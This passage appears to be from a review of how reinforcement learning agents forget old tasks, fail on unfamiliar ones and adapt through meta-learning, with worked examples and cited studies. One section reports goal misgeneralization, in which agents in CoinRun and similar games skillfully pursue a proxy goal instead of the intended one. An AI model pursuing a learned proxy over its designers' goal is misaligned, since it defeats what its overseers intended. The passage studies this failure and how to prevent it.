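
At 0 degrees, the second version is like the ambiguous junction, where city and country need different actions, and no weights can solve both tasks. At any larger angle, the weights (1, b) with b = −(1 + cos t)/sin t solve both, but they may be far away, since b is −1.7 at 60 degrees and −11.4 at 10 degrees. The city error equals b² sin² t cos² t in both versions, with b = 1 in the first.

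Forgetting is therefore worst at intermediate task similarity when a nearby set of weights solves both tasks, but it is worst between the most similar tasks when almost identical inputs need different responses.

### Repeated tasks and gradual change

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) generalises the first version of the example. Its motivating case is a car's pedestrian detector trained in one kind of place after another, such as a city, a forest and a desert. The paper studies linear models with more weights than any single task needs, and assumes that one set of weights of limited size solves every task.

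When tasks have many inputs, several angles describe how two tasks relate. Evron and colleagues prove that training on each task once causes no forgetting, whatever the correct outputs are, if and only if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees. Otherwise, worst-case forgetting follows the same formula, cos² θ (1 − cos² θ), using the angle that gives the largest value.

Repeating the tasks changes which angle is worst. In the two-weight example, after ten rounds of city training followed by country training, the city error is (cos² t)¹⁹ sin² t. At 45 degrees, it has fallen from 0.25 to about one millionth. The error is now largest near 13 degrees, where it is about 0.019. When tasks are nearly aligned, switching between them does little damage at first, but each round brings the weights only slightly closer to the shared solution.

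A gradual change can do more damage than an abrupt one. Suppose the input turns from the city direction to one at 90 degrees in ten steps of 9 degrees, and the model trains to completion at each step. The weights (1, 1) solve every task, yet the final city error is 0.78. If training had jumped straight to 90 degrees, the city error would have been 0. Evron and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a long enough sequence of tasks can make a model forget almost everything. But if the same tasks repeat in a fixed cycle or in random order, the worst-case error shrinks towards zero.

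Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, cover learners that see each example only once and a broader class of losses. Their upper bounds never fall as the distance between the tasks' best weights grows, and they acknowledge that such bounds cannot reproduce a peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity. They define forgetting by how far the weights end up from the old task's solution. In the two-weight example at 90 degrees, the weights move from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a squared distance of 1, although the city error stays at 0.

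### Similarity in neural networks

A linear model cannot learn new features, meaning new ways of combining its inputs into useful signals. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) analyses small neural networks, which can learn them. A fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a student network learns to reproduce the labels. A second teacher then replaces the first. The experimenter chooses both teachers' weights and so controls how similar the tasks are. In the main analysis, similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights. The student has enough neurons to learn both tasks.

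Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error over time, and simulations closely matched them. The student forgot most when the teachers were moderately similar, as earlier experiments with image classifiers had found. When the teachers used the same features, the error on the first task rose quickly after the switch but then fell most of the way back. When their features were unrelated, the error stayed level for a while and then rose moderately. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can devote separate neurons to unrelated teachers, and that this is harder when the teachers partly overlap.

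Their student has separate output weights for each task and always uses the ones for the current task. It can therefore give opposite answers based on the same features, which the two-weight model could not do at 0 degrees. Further simulations also varied the similarity of the teachers' output weights. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when features and output weights were about equally similar. The results also depended on when the student was tested, because very similar tasks could cause large losses that later training repaired. The pairs of tasks that caused the most forgetting soon after the switch could therefore differ from those that caused the most by the end of training.

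Conflicting tasks come back into the picture when one set of output weights serves every task. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, analysed deep, wide networks of this kind. In a simplified version of their theory, the error on the first task after training on the second is

F = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

Here γ_RF measures how much the tasks rely on the same features, and γ_rule measures how similarly they use the shared features. If both are 1, or both are 0, nothing is lost. If the features are the same but the rules are unrelated, γ_RF is 1, γ_rule is 0, and the error is 2. If the features are the same but the rule is reversed, γ_rule is −1 and the error is 4, as at 0 degrees in the conflicting example.

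Shan and colleagues tested the formula on image tasks, varying how many images two tasks shared and how many of those images changed labels. The difference between the two quantities predicted the forgetting, and the overall overlap between the inputs had no separate effect. By this account, scenery shared by city and country roads would cause interference only if the right action depended on it. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which reviews related theory, describes another analysis in which tasks that pull in opposite directions do the most harm.

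Separate output weights made forgetting milder in Shan and colleagues' theory. But when the tasks were dissimilar enough, they also made the network fail to generalize on the new task, even though it kept its old skills perfectly.

### Does a larger network forget less?

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that the effect of task similarity on forgetting depends on the size of the model. They start with one linear task and create a second by randomly rotating a share α of its input space. When the model has far more weights than the task needs, worst-case expected forgetting, normalized for the size of the data and the solution, is close to α²(1 − α)². It peaks at 0.0625 when half the space is rotated and falls to zero when all of it is. When the model has only just enough weights, forgetting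 is about 2α, so it is greatest when the tasks are least similar.

In the two-weight example, two random directions are about 45 degrees apart on average, which is the worst angle for compatible tasks. With thousands of weights, they are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. Unrelated tasks that interfere in a small model therefore barely affect each other in a large one.

Goldfarb and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a central square of images of handwritten digits and saw a similar pattern in neural networks that classified them. In a network with 400 neurons per layer, forgetting was greatest when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, in images 28 pixels wide. With only 20 neurons per layer, the peak was weaker, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

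Adding neurons doesn't always reduce forgetting. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) finds a benefit when training stops early and the weights stay close to their starting values, but it cites earlier work in which the benefit shrinks as networks grow. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), the benefit depends on how the designer scales the network's weights and updates with its width. Larger networks forgot less under a scaling that leaves the internal features almost unchanged in very wide networks, but not under one that keeps features changing at any width.

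### A test with a reinforcement learning agent

All these results on similarity come from supervised learning, in which the learner receives the correct outputs. In a master's thesis, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Graham (2023) looked for an effect of similarity in reinforcement learning. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each state. It stored these estimates in a table rather than a neural network, but used the same table for every task, so later training could overwrite earlier entries.

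The agent had to cross a map from the westernmost point to the easternmost in as few steps as possible. Graham made related maps by shifting the layout near the center, which changed some of the connections. Each agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original map and another 2,500 on an altered one, then returned to the original. Graham ran 100 trials with maps of three sizes.

The change in the number of steps on the original map ranged from almost zero to about 7,000. Graham found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity. On the two smaller map sizes, average forgetting was lowest at intermediate similarity and higher at both extremes, the opposite of a peak in the middle. The largest maps showed no clear pattern.

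This is weak evidence that similarity makes no difference. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that improved counted as having forgotten. The agent responded only to which points were connected, but comparing the connections directly took too much computation, so the similarity score combined two measures of the maps' geometry instead. Few pairs of maps were very similar or very different.

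The test probably added a lot of noise, because the agent chose its actions partly at random. With Graham's discount factor of 0.9, an action that starts a 20-step route to the goal has a true value of about 0.135, and one that first takes a step back has a value of about 0.109. Even an agent that had learned both values perfectly would choose the better action only about 1.3 times as often as the worse one, so a long walk could be due to chance rather than a lost skill.

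### What reinforcement learning adds

Agents that estimate values, as Graham's did, can change their behavior abruptly after a small update. If an agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates are 0.50 for "left" and 0.49 for "right", lowering the estimate for "left" by 0.02 makes the agent turn right instead of left. Sanati and colleagues cite earlier work on this effect, known as policy churn, in which a few updates changed the preferred action for a large share of possible inputs.

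Errors can also spread between states, because Q-learning updates each estimate partly from the estimate for the next state. Suppose country training wrongly raises the highest value at one city junction by 1. When the agent next trains on city trips, the target for the action leading to that junction is too high by 0.9, and the error can then spread to earlier states on the route.

A more basic difference is that a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so a change in its policy changes what it learns from next. Suppose the agent learned to handle a busy roundabout at the end of a shortcut, but later training on country roads made it less likely to take the shortcut. The developer then adds city trips back into the training. Over 1,000 of these trips, the agent gets 500 chances to correct its mistakes at the roundabout if it takes the shortcut half the time, but only 10 if it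 takes it 1% of the time. Meanwhile, updates from other roads keep changing the shared weights, so the skill can keep fading even though the roundabout is part of the training task.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) illustrates this feedback using a task with two states and a policy with one weight, θ. At θ = 1, the agent has the useful skill of moving to the second state and staying there. A small random change in θ makes it visit the first state more often. Learning there pushes θ further from 1, which leads to more visits to the first state. Training ends near θ = 0.08, where the agent has lost the skill.

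The paper also describes a "state coverage gap," which arises when an agent's earlier training covered only the later part of a task. The agent must first learn the opening states, which can make it forget how to act in the later ones before it reaches them again.

A new policy's own experience may therefore give no sign of what it has lost. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by weighting each state by how often the old policy visited it in the old task:

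CF = Σ μ_old(s) · d(π_new(· | s), π_old(· | s))

The sum runs over all states, μ_old(s) is the old policy's share of visits to state s, and d measures how much the two policies' choices differ in that state. One option for d is KL divergence, which researchers have also used to predict forgetting in language models. If the old policy spent 40% of its time at roundabouts, and the new one differs from it by 0.9 there and not at all elsewhere, the measure is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the new policy avoids roundabouts, weighting by its visits instead would give 0.

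Sun and colleagues measure forgetting by changes in behavior, not lost reward, so an agent that switched to an equally good route would count as having forgotten the old one.

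## Tests of agents that no longer learn

An experimenter trains an agent, freezes its weights, changes something specific about the task, such as the scenery or the friction of the road, and measures how far the score falls. The test doesn't change the policy, so the agent can't have forgotten anything, and a fall is evidence of new-task failure rather than regression.

The result also applies only to the changes the experimenter made. None of the earlier studies that Wibowo and colleagues chose for comparison had changed how the agent observes its surroundings or how a computer runs the agent's policy.

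### Choices that affect the score

A policy gives each action a probability, and a tester can have the agent either draw actions at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared the two rules on eight games from Procgen, a suite of generated video games. PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 100 new ones. On the new levels of the game Miner, the same agents averaged 5.93 when they drew their actions at random and 0.60 when they took the most probable action, which was below the 1.17 scored by a program that pressed buttons at random.

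In another game, Fruitbot, taking the most probable action scored higher than drawing actions at random, so no simple correction converts scores from one method into scores from the other. An agent that never varies its choices may repeat a failing move indefinitely, as Ghosh and colleagues' image-guessing agent did, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. He also checked the released code of eleven earlier projects that tested agents on new Procgen levels. All eleven drew actions at random for agents of this type, and nine had copied that choice from other code instead of setting it for the test.

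### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) separately measured how agents perform on unfamiliar tasks within the range of conditions they trained on and outside it. It used six simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each problem had a fixed version with default physical properties, a random version that varied them within a range, and an extreme version that took values from just outside that range. For example, a pendulum's length was 1 in the fixed version, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.75 or 1.25 to 1.5 in the extreme version.

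Interpolation here means training and testing on the random version. The extrapolation score combines three tests under conditions the agent had not trained on (training version first): fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme. PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes when it trained and tested on the fixed version. Its interpolation score was 71% and its extrapolation score was 48%. On the hopping robot, the corresponding figures were 86%, 40% and 10%.

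Part of the decline may come from the difficulty of the tasks, since a very long, light pole is harder to balance however the agent was trained. The extrapolation score is also a geometric mean, so it falls steeply if the agent does badly on any one of the three tests. Success rates of 90%, 40% and 5% would give a score of 26%, although their ordinary average is 45%.

New Procgen levels mostly test interpolation, because the same generator produces the training and test levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced the suite in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and trained PPO agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. Agents with few training levels still did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. When the levels always came in the same order during training, agents seemed to become competent at the early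 ones but did very badly once the order was random.

Training agents longer on the same levels doesn't necessarily improve their performance on new ones. In the game Heist, Keshari trained agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, and their score on new levels was indistinguishable from that of random play. Extending the training to 25 million steps brought their score on the 200 levels to 6.94, well above the 3.54 that random play achieved, but did not improve their score on new levels.

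These results suggest that an agent might need to train in thousands of cities before it drives as well in a new city as in the ones it trained in, but they don't show that it would then drive well in the countryside.

### Driving under changed conditions

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) compared country and city driving directly. The study varied five factors: rural or urban scenery, season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. Its simulator, VISTA, turns recordings of real drives into photorealistic scenes that respond to the agent's steering, so a mistake affects what the agent sees next. A drive lasted up to 200 steps, a little under seven seconds, and succeeded if no failure ended it early.

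The main set of agents learned on dry rural roads in summer, by day and with cars. The average losses from changing a single factor were:

| Change | Fall in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Summer to fall | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |

The scenery shifted from country to city, the opposite of the city navigation agent's move. The direction may matter a great deal, since the loss was 31% going from day to night but 67% going from night to day. A city-trained driver could therefore lose much more or much less than 31% in the country.

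When several changes were combined, the performance loss differed from the sum of their separate losses. Moving from rural day to urban night reduced performance by 29%, slightly less than either change did alone, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible again. Changing both from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81%.

Network design made a large difference. Averaged over the unfamiliar conditions, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 37% of drives and a convolutional network, a long-established design for images, in 40%. A vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another, succeeded in 57%. The transformer succeeded in every drive under its training conditions, but in only 63% with one factor changed, 56% with two and 49% with three.

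Agents that used features from large pretrained image models did far better. The best of them, built on BLIP-2, averaged 88.5% and stayed close to that level with three factors changed. But BLIP-2 had learned from a huge collection of images that probably included night scenes and city streets, so the test conditions were more familiar to the complete system than its driving data suggest. The agent also took more than two seconds to make each decision, which is far too slow to steer a moving car.

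### What imitators reveal about reinforcement learning

Mallak and Maalouf trained their agents to imitate recorded controls, not by reinforcement learning. Some of the findings should still carry over. A reinforcement learning agent with the same camera and a similar network, trained only by day, would receive the same dark images at night and would not have learned to interpret them. The study is therefore reasonable evidence about which changes make camera images hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about how many drives a reinforcement learning agent would fail, because such an agent has practised recovering from its own mistakes.

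Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, compared two agents with the same policy network in Habitat, a simulator of indoor navigation. One learned with PPO, and the other learned by imitating the shortest routes. Both trained in four buildings. On routes from training, the imitator succeeded about 96% of the time and took shorter paths than the PPO agent. On new routes through the same buildings, the PPO agent succeeded 97% of the time and the imitator succeeded less often. The PPO agent also did better in 14 buildings that neither agent had seen.

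Doubling the number of demonstrations did not close the gap in success rate, but it nearly closed the gap on a stricter measure, which multiplies each success by the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled. A robot that walks 12 metres when the shortest path is 10 scores 0.83, and one that never arrives scores 0. The imitator's score on this measure equalled its success rate, so it took the shortest path whenever it reached the goal. Song suggests that PPO combines pieces of earlier, mostly failed attempts into new routes. A simpler possibility is that PPO had practised in the places that wrong turns lead to. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

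Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in robot arms. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, they trained policies to pick up objects and put them down, then tested them with new kinds of objects and new starting positions. Performance dropped sharply for the policy that only imitated demonstrations on the real robot. It dropped less for the policy that also imitated simulated demonstrations, and least for the one that then practised in simulation by reinforcement learning. The comparison used one trained policy per method, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap. Both studies nonetheless suggest that the drop measured in an agent trained by imitation may overestimate the drop in one trained by reinforcement learning.

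### Robots on unfamiliar ground

Reinforcement learning agents can still fail almost completely when the layout changes. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train agents to control a simulated wheeled robot on four kinds of map: open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and layouts assembled from tiles, such as warehouses and caverns. The robot measured distances with a laser scanner and had 51 seconds to reach its goal. They then tested each agent on 1,000 new maps of each kind. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

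| Trained on | Open | Maze | Passages | Tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiled | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 |

The agent trained on open maps scored 96 points lower in mazes than on open maps, and 72 points lower in mazes than the agent trained there. The maze-trained agent scored higher on open maps than in mazes, so comparing it with its own training performance shows no failure. However, it scored 15 points lower on open maps than the agent trained on them, so the conclusion depends on which comparison is used.

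In mazes, the agent trained on open maps drove straight towards the goal and hit a wall in 97% of attempts. The agent trained in mazes had learned a speed that suited corridors, so in open space it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

In a separate experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained agents on all four kinds of map and gave some of them directions along a path planned by a standard route-finding algorithm. The directions raised success in mazes from 70% to 99%, while a memory of recent observations raised it only to 81%. Agents with directions needed to learn only how to move safely from one point to the next, which varies less between maps than finding a route does.

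A test of a still larger change, from farmland to the Moon, is harder to interpret. Santra, Robbins and Yoshida (2025), in *Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cross-Domain Navigation*, trained a rover with PPO on a simulated farm. They then replaced the trees with boulders, turned the ground grey, and set the gravity and friction to lunar values. The rover reached its goal in 47% of attempts, averaged over ten runs, and in 73% in the best run. Santra and colleagues regard this as effective transfer, but they report no success rate for the farm, so the move to lunar conditions could have reduced the rover's performance only slightly or by more than half. They also made all the changes at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

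### Unfamiliar or just harder?

Comparing an agent with a controller that doesn't learn can help show whether the agent does poorly because a task is unfamiliar or because it is hard. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulated cloud service, where agents decide how many copies of a program to run as requests arrive. Running too many copies wastes money, while running too few causes slowdowns or errors, each of which counts as a violation. The agents trained on one workload, in which demand wandered at random, and then handled five others without further training.

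For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule that aims to keep the processors 70% busy. If four copies are running at 90%, the rule multiplies 4 by 90/70, gets 5.14 and rounds up to six copies. The average numbers of violations were:

| Workload | PPO | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random wandering (used in training) | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 |
| Steady increase | 0 | 0 |
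| Random bursts | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| One sudden spike | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO generalized to the three smooth workloads but failed to extrapolate to the bursts and the spike. The evidence for that failure is weak. PPO had 12.6 violations even on the workload it trained on, and its results varied widely between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 17.8 on the spike. The fixed rule also had more violations on the bursts and the spike than on the wandering workload. Unfamiliarity cannot explain this, because the rule was never trained, so those workloads are probably just harder. Agents trained on bursts would have provided a better test, but the study included none.

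The rule was cheaper than PPO on all six workloads and had fewer violations on the spike. PPO had less than half as many violations as the rule on the bursts, but cost 24% more. Which controller is better therefore depends on the workload and on how much a violation costs.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also fail by keeping its skills in a new environment but using them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization, and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

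The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. The agent had been rewarded only for collecting the coin, but running to the right had always earned that reward. Similarly, a driving agent trained only on downtown addresses might drive competently to the center of every village, wherever the address was.

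In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

The word "goal" describes the agent's behavior and need not correspond to anything stored in the network. Running to the end of a CoinRun level would fit the goal "move right" as well as the goal "reach the tall wall." Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, and the results fit "move right" better. Their formal definition depends on whether the agent's behavior is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary policy.

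Success rates alone can hide an agent's failure to learn the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected displaced coins in 55.5% of levels, and an agent with standard training did so in about 59%, a difference of only 3.63 points. The paper attributes this difference to skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Without the baseline, the 59% rate might suggest that the trained agent partly understood the goal.

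In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the agent's results, but when the decision to ask depended on the network's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further analysis suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin, so the agent would have had no way to notice that the coin had moved.

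A little variety in training can prevent the failure. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the work and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. More variety was needed in mazes, where an agent trained to find cheese near one corner kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

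Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that concentrate training on environments where the agent has high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. Agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on a fixed mix of environments, but the methods did not always prevent it.

### What broader training buys

Most of the benefit of broader training comes from including tasks that would otherwise be unfamiliar. Jestel and colleagues' agent trained on all four kinds of map succeeded in 77% of mazes, compared with 3% for an agent trained only on open maps, but the first agent had practised in mazes. The study had no fifth kind of map, so it could not test whether training on more kinds of map helped with a new one.

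Training on more varied maps may help an agent on unfamiliar kinds of map. Among the agents trained on a single kind, the one trained on tiled maps, which were the most varied, averaged 84% on the three kinds it had not seen. The corresponding averages were 75% for the passage agent, 64% for the maze agent and 34% for the open-map agent. However, some of the tiled maps were labyrinths and others contained open areas, so the tests were less unfamiliar to that agent than to the others.

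Mallak and Maalouf's BLIP-2 agent succeeded in 60.6% of daytime city drives after training only on rural roads by day. When its training also included rural roads at night, it succeeded in 70.1%, although it had still seen no city roads. Each test had about 100 drives, so chance could account for some of the rise. The gain did not extend to rainy city roads, where success fell from 80.7% to 78.7%.

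More recordings of the same conditions also helped. Using only summer recordings, increasing the number of drives from 5 to 14 raised average success under unfamiliar conditions from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 11.8 points comes from comparing 5 drives recorded in spring with 14 recorded in summer.

Focusing training on difficult conditions can also help. Packer and colleagues tested a method that trains the agent on every episode at first, and later only on the 10% of episodes where it does worst. With PPO, this method raised the extrapolation score from 48% to 59%. With A2C, another standard algorithm, agents usually failed to learn even the fixed version of the tasks.

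### What broader training costs

A broadly trained agent may do worse on the main task than a specialist. This is a drawback of broad training rather than regression, because the broad agent never had the specialist's skill.

In several studies, broader training reduced performance only slightly. Jestel and colleagues' agent trained on all four kinds of map was at most 0.4 points behind the specialist for each kind, and slightly ahead in mazes and passages. It had the same total amount of training as each specialist, so only about a quarter as much practice on each kind. When Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights to the training of their BLIP-2 agent, its success on rural roads by day went from 100% to 98.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding city roads as well had a larger side effect, lowering success on snowy rural roads, which were never part of the training, from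 99.4% to 94.1%.

Varied training can even improve performance on the main task. Packer and colleagues found that agents trained on varied physical properties sometimes did better on the default version than agents trained only on it. Cobbe and colleagues found that in many Procgen games, adding levels to the training set also raised the score on the training levels once the set passed a certain size. They suggest that the easier levels prepare the agent for the harder ones.

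Training in varied environments had a clearer drawback in indoor navigation. Song's agents trained in four buildings did better in new buildings than agents trained in one, but worse in the buildings they had trained in, on both old and new routes. The drop was larger for the imitator than for the PPO agent. Song suspects that similar starting points and goals require different paths in different buildings. If so, the problem resembles the ambiguous junction, where city and country look the same but need different actions. The laser scans of Jestel and colleagues' robot usually showed whether it was in a corridor or an open space, which may be why varied training hurt its performance so little.

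## Tests of agents built to adapt during use

An agent trained in the city and built to adapt can use its first country trips to improve later ones, while a fixed agent can apply only what it learned in the city. However, the adapting agent usually learned how to adapt during its city training too.

Most agents of this kind come from meta-reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one task over a trial, which can contain several episodes. The outer loop changes the agent so that the inner loop works better across the training tasks. For the navigation agent, a trial might be ten trips in one town, and the outer loop would favor agents that learn a town quickly. Beck and colleagues note that agents may gain this speed by giving up generality, because training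 fits the learning procedure itself to the training tasks.

### Three ways to adapt

RL², introduced in 2016, stores experience in the hidden state of a recurrent network. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended. It combines these inputs with the hidden state to produce an action and a new hidden state. The weights stay fixed during use. In the standard design, the hidden state carries over between the episodes of a trial, so the agent can learn to explore in the first episode and go straight to the goal in the second.

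If the agent trained only in cities, it learned to use its hidden state to record differences between cities. On a gravel lane, the hidden state may end up close to one that represented a quiet suburb, and the agent will then drive as if it were in that suburb. The hidden state may also reach values that the rest of the network never learned to use. More trips won't necessarily help, because the rule that updates the hidden state is fixed.

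MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, changes the weights instead. It looks for starting weights θ from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. The agent makes some trips, estimates its loss L (here the negative of its return) and takes a step of size α:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

The outer loop adjusts θ so that the adapted weights θ′ perform well on the training tasks. In the country, the same update formula still pushes the weights towards higher returns if the trips contain some information about what earns a reward. Suppose that after training in the city, the agent chooses action A at a junction 99% of the time and action B the other 1%, but only B earns a reward in the country. Over 20 visits, the chance that it never tries B is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If it never tries B, every reward is zero. The basic policy gradient weights each action by the reward that followed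 it, so the gradient is also zero and the agent learns nothing.

PEARL infers a task code, a short list of numbers that describes the current task. An encoder network computes evidence about the code from recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. PEARL starts with a wide range of possible codes and narrows it as evidence arrives. The policy takes the code and the current state as input. A related method, VariBAD, trains its encoder to predict how the environment will behave and gives the policy the encoder's current estimate of the task, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.

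Lee and Chung's *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (2021) describes two ways task codes can fail on unfamiliar tasks. The encoder may give the task the wrong code, such as giving the countryside the code of a city with light traffic. Or it may produce a suitable new code that the policy cannot use because it never trained with that code. In their tests, PEARL had trouble with unfamiliar codes even after collecting experience of the new task. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk diagonally after training to walk in four directions at right angles.

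### Consistency in principle and in practice

A learning method is consistent if it eventually finds the best solution to any task, given unlimited data from that task. Researchers usually class MAML as consistent because it adapts by gradient descent, the same general procedure that trains agents from scratch. They class RL², PEARL and VariBAD as inconsistent because nothing guarantees that a fixed network will find the best solution to a task unlike its training tasks, however much data it receives.

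Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that deep reinforcement learning typically lacks this guarantee even when it starts from scratch. They therefore tested whether the label predicts what happens with a limited amount of data. Their consistency score is

c = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

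R_adapted is the return of the meta-trained agent after it adapts to the new task. R_scratch is the return of a specialist with the same design and budget, and R_untrained is the return of a network with random weights. A score of 1 means the adapted agent matches the specialist, so there is no new-task failure by that standard. A score of 0 means it does no better than an untrained network.

In Xiong and colleagues' navigation test, an agent started at the center of a circle and had to find a goal on the edge. The training goals were all in one quarter of the edge, such as the left, and the test goals were in another. With dense rewards, the reward rose as the agent approached the goal. With sparse rewards, it was zero unless the agent came within a set distance. They also tested a simulated running robot at unfamiliar speeds, and agents that switched between this robot and a four-legged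 one. They ran RL² and VariBAD in their standard form, with fixed weights, and in a version that kept updating all the weights on the new task. The table shows average scores on unfamiliar tasks over three training runs.

| Method | Dense navigation | Sparse navigation | New speeds | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
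| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

With fixed weights, RL² and VariBAD did no better than an untrained network on most tests, and worse in dense navigation. An agent that heads left when the goal is on the right ends up farther from it than one that wanders near the center. Updating the weights largely solved the problem. VariBAD then did about as well as MAML on two of the four tests and better on a third. Xiong and colleagues did not test PEARL.

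The agents didn't necessarily adapt quickly to reach these scores. In dense navigation, the methods that updated their weights had up to two million steps, or 20,000 episodes, to adapt. RL² and VariBAD with updated weights took longer than training from scratch on most of the unfamiliar tasks, so their earlier training had slowed them down. MAML was faster than training from scratch on some tasks and slower on others.

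### The effect of poor exploration

MAML scored zero in sparse navigation because it searched only where its training goals had been. It never came near a goal on the other side, so its gradients stayed at zero during adaptation. Consistency describes what a method can learn from unlimited data, but here the agent's policy kept it from collecting any useful data.

VariBAD did better when its weights were updated, partly by chance. A version trained to go left kept following the same path while its weights were fixed, but once updates began, it wandered and sometimes went right. Xiong and colleagues suggest that changes to the encoder and to the network's value estimates disturbed the policy enough to make it try new actions. They note that this effect is quite random and doesn't ensure that the agent will find the goal.

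Lee and Chung found a similar weakness in a grid with 18 possible training goals and 27 different test goals. The agent had four episodes to find and exploit each goal, and two episodes were enough to visit every square. RL² and VariBAD became optimal on the training goals, but VariBAD failed on most of the test goals. RL² did fairly well on the test goals early in training, then got worse as it fitted the training goals more closely. A sensible agent would first check the squares where goals had appeared before and then search the rest, but training never rewarded that further search.

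Further meta-training on many tasks of the new kind can help. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to adapt to cities in one country and must now handle those in another. The car could continue its meta-training across a selection of the new cities instead of adapting to each one separately. When they applied this approach to sparse navigation, VariBAD scored 0.79 and RL² 0.71, measured against agents meta-trained from scratch on the new tasks. MAML still scored about zero.

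### Reusing old experience

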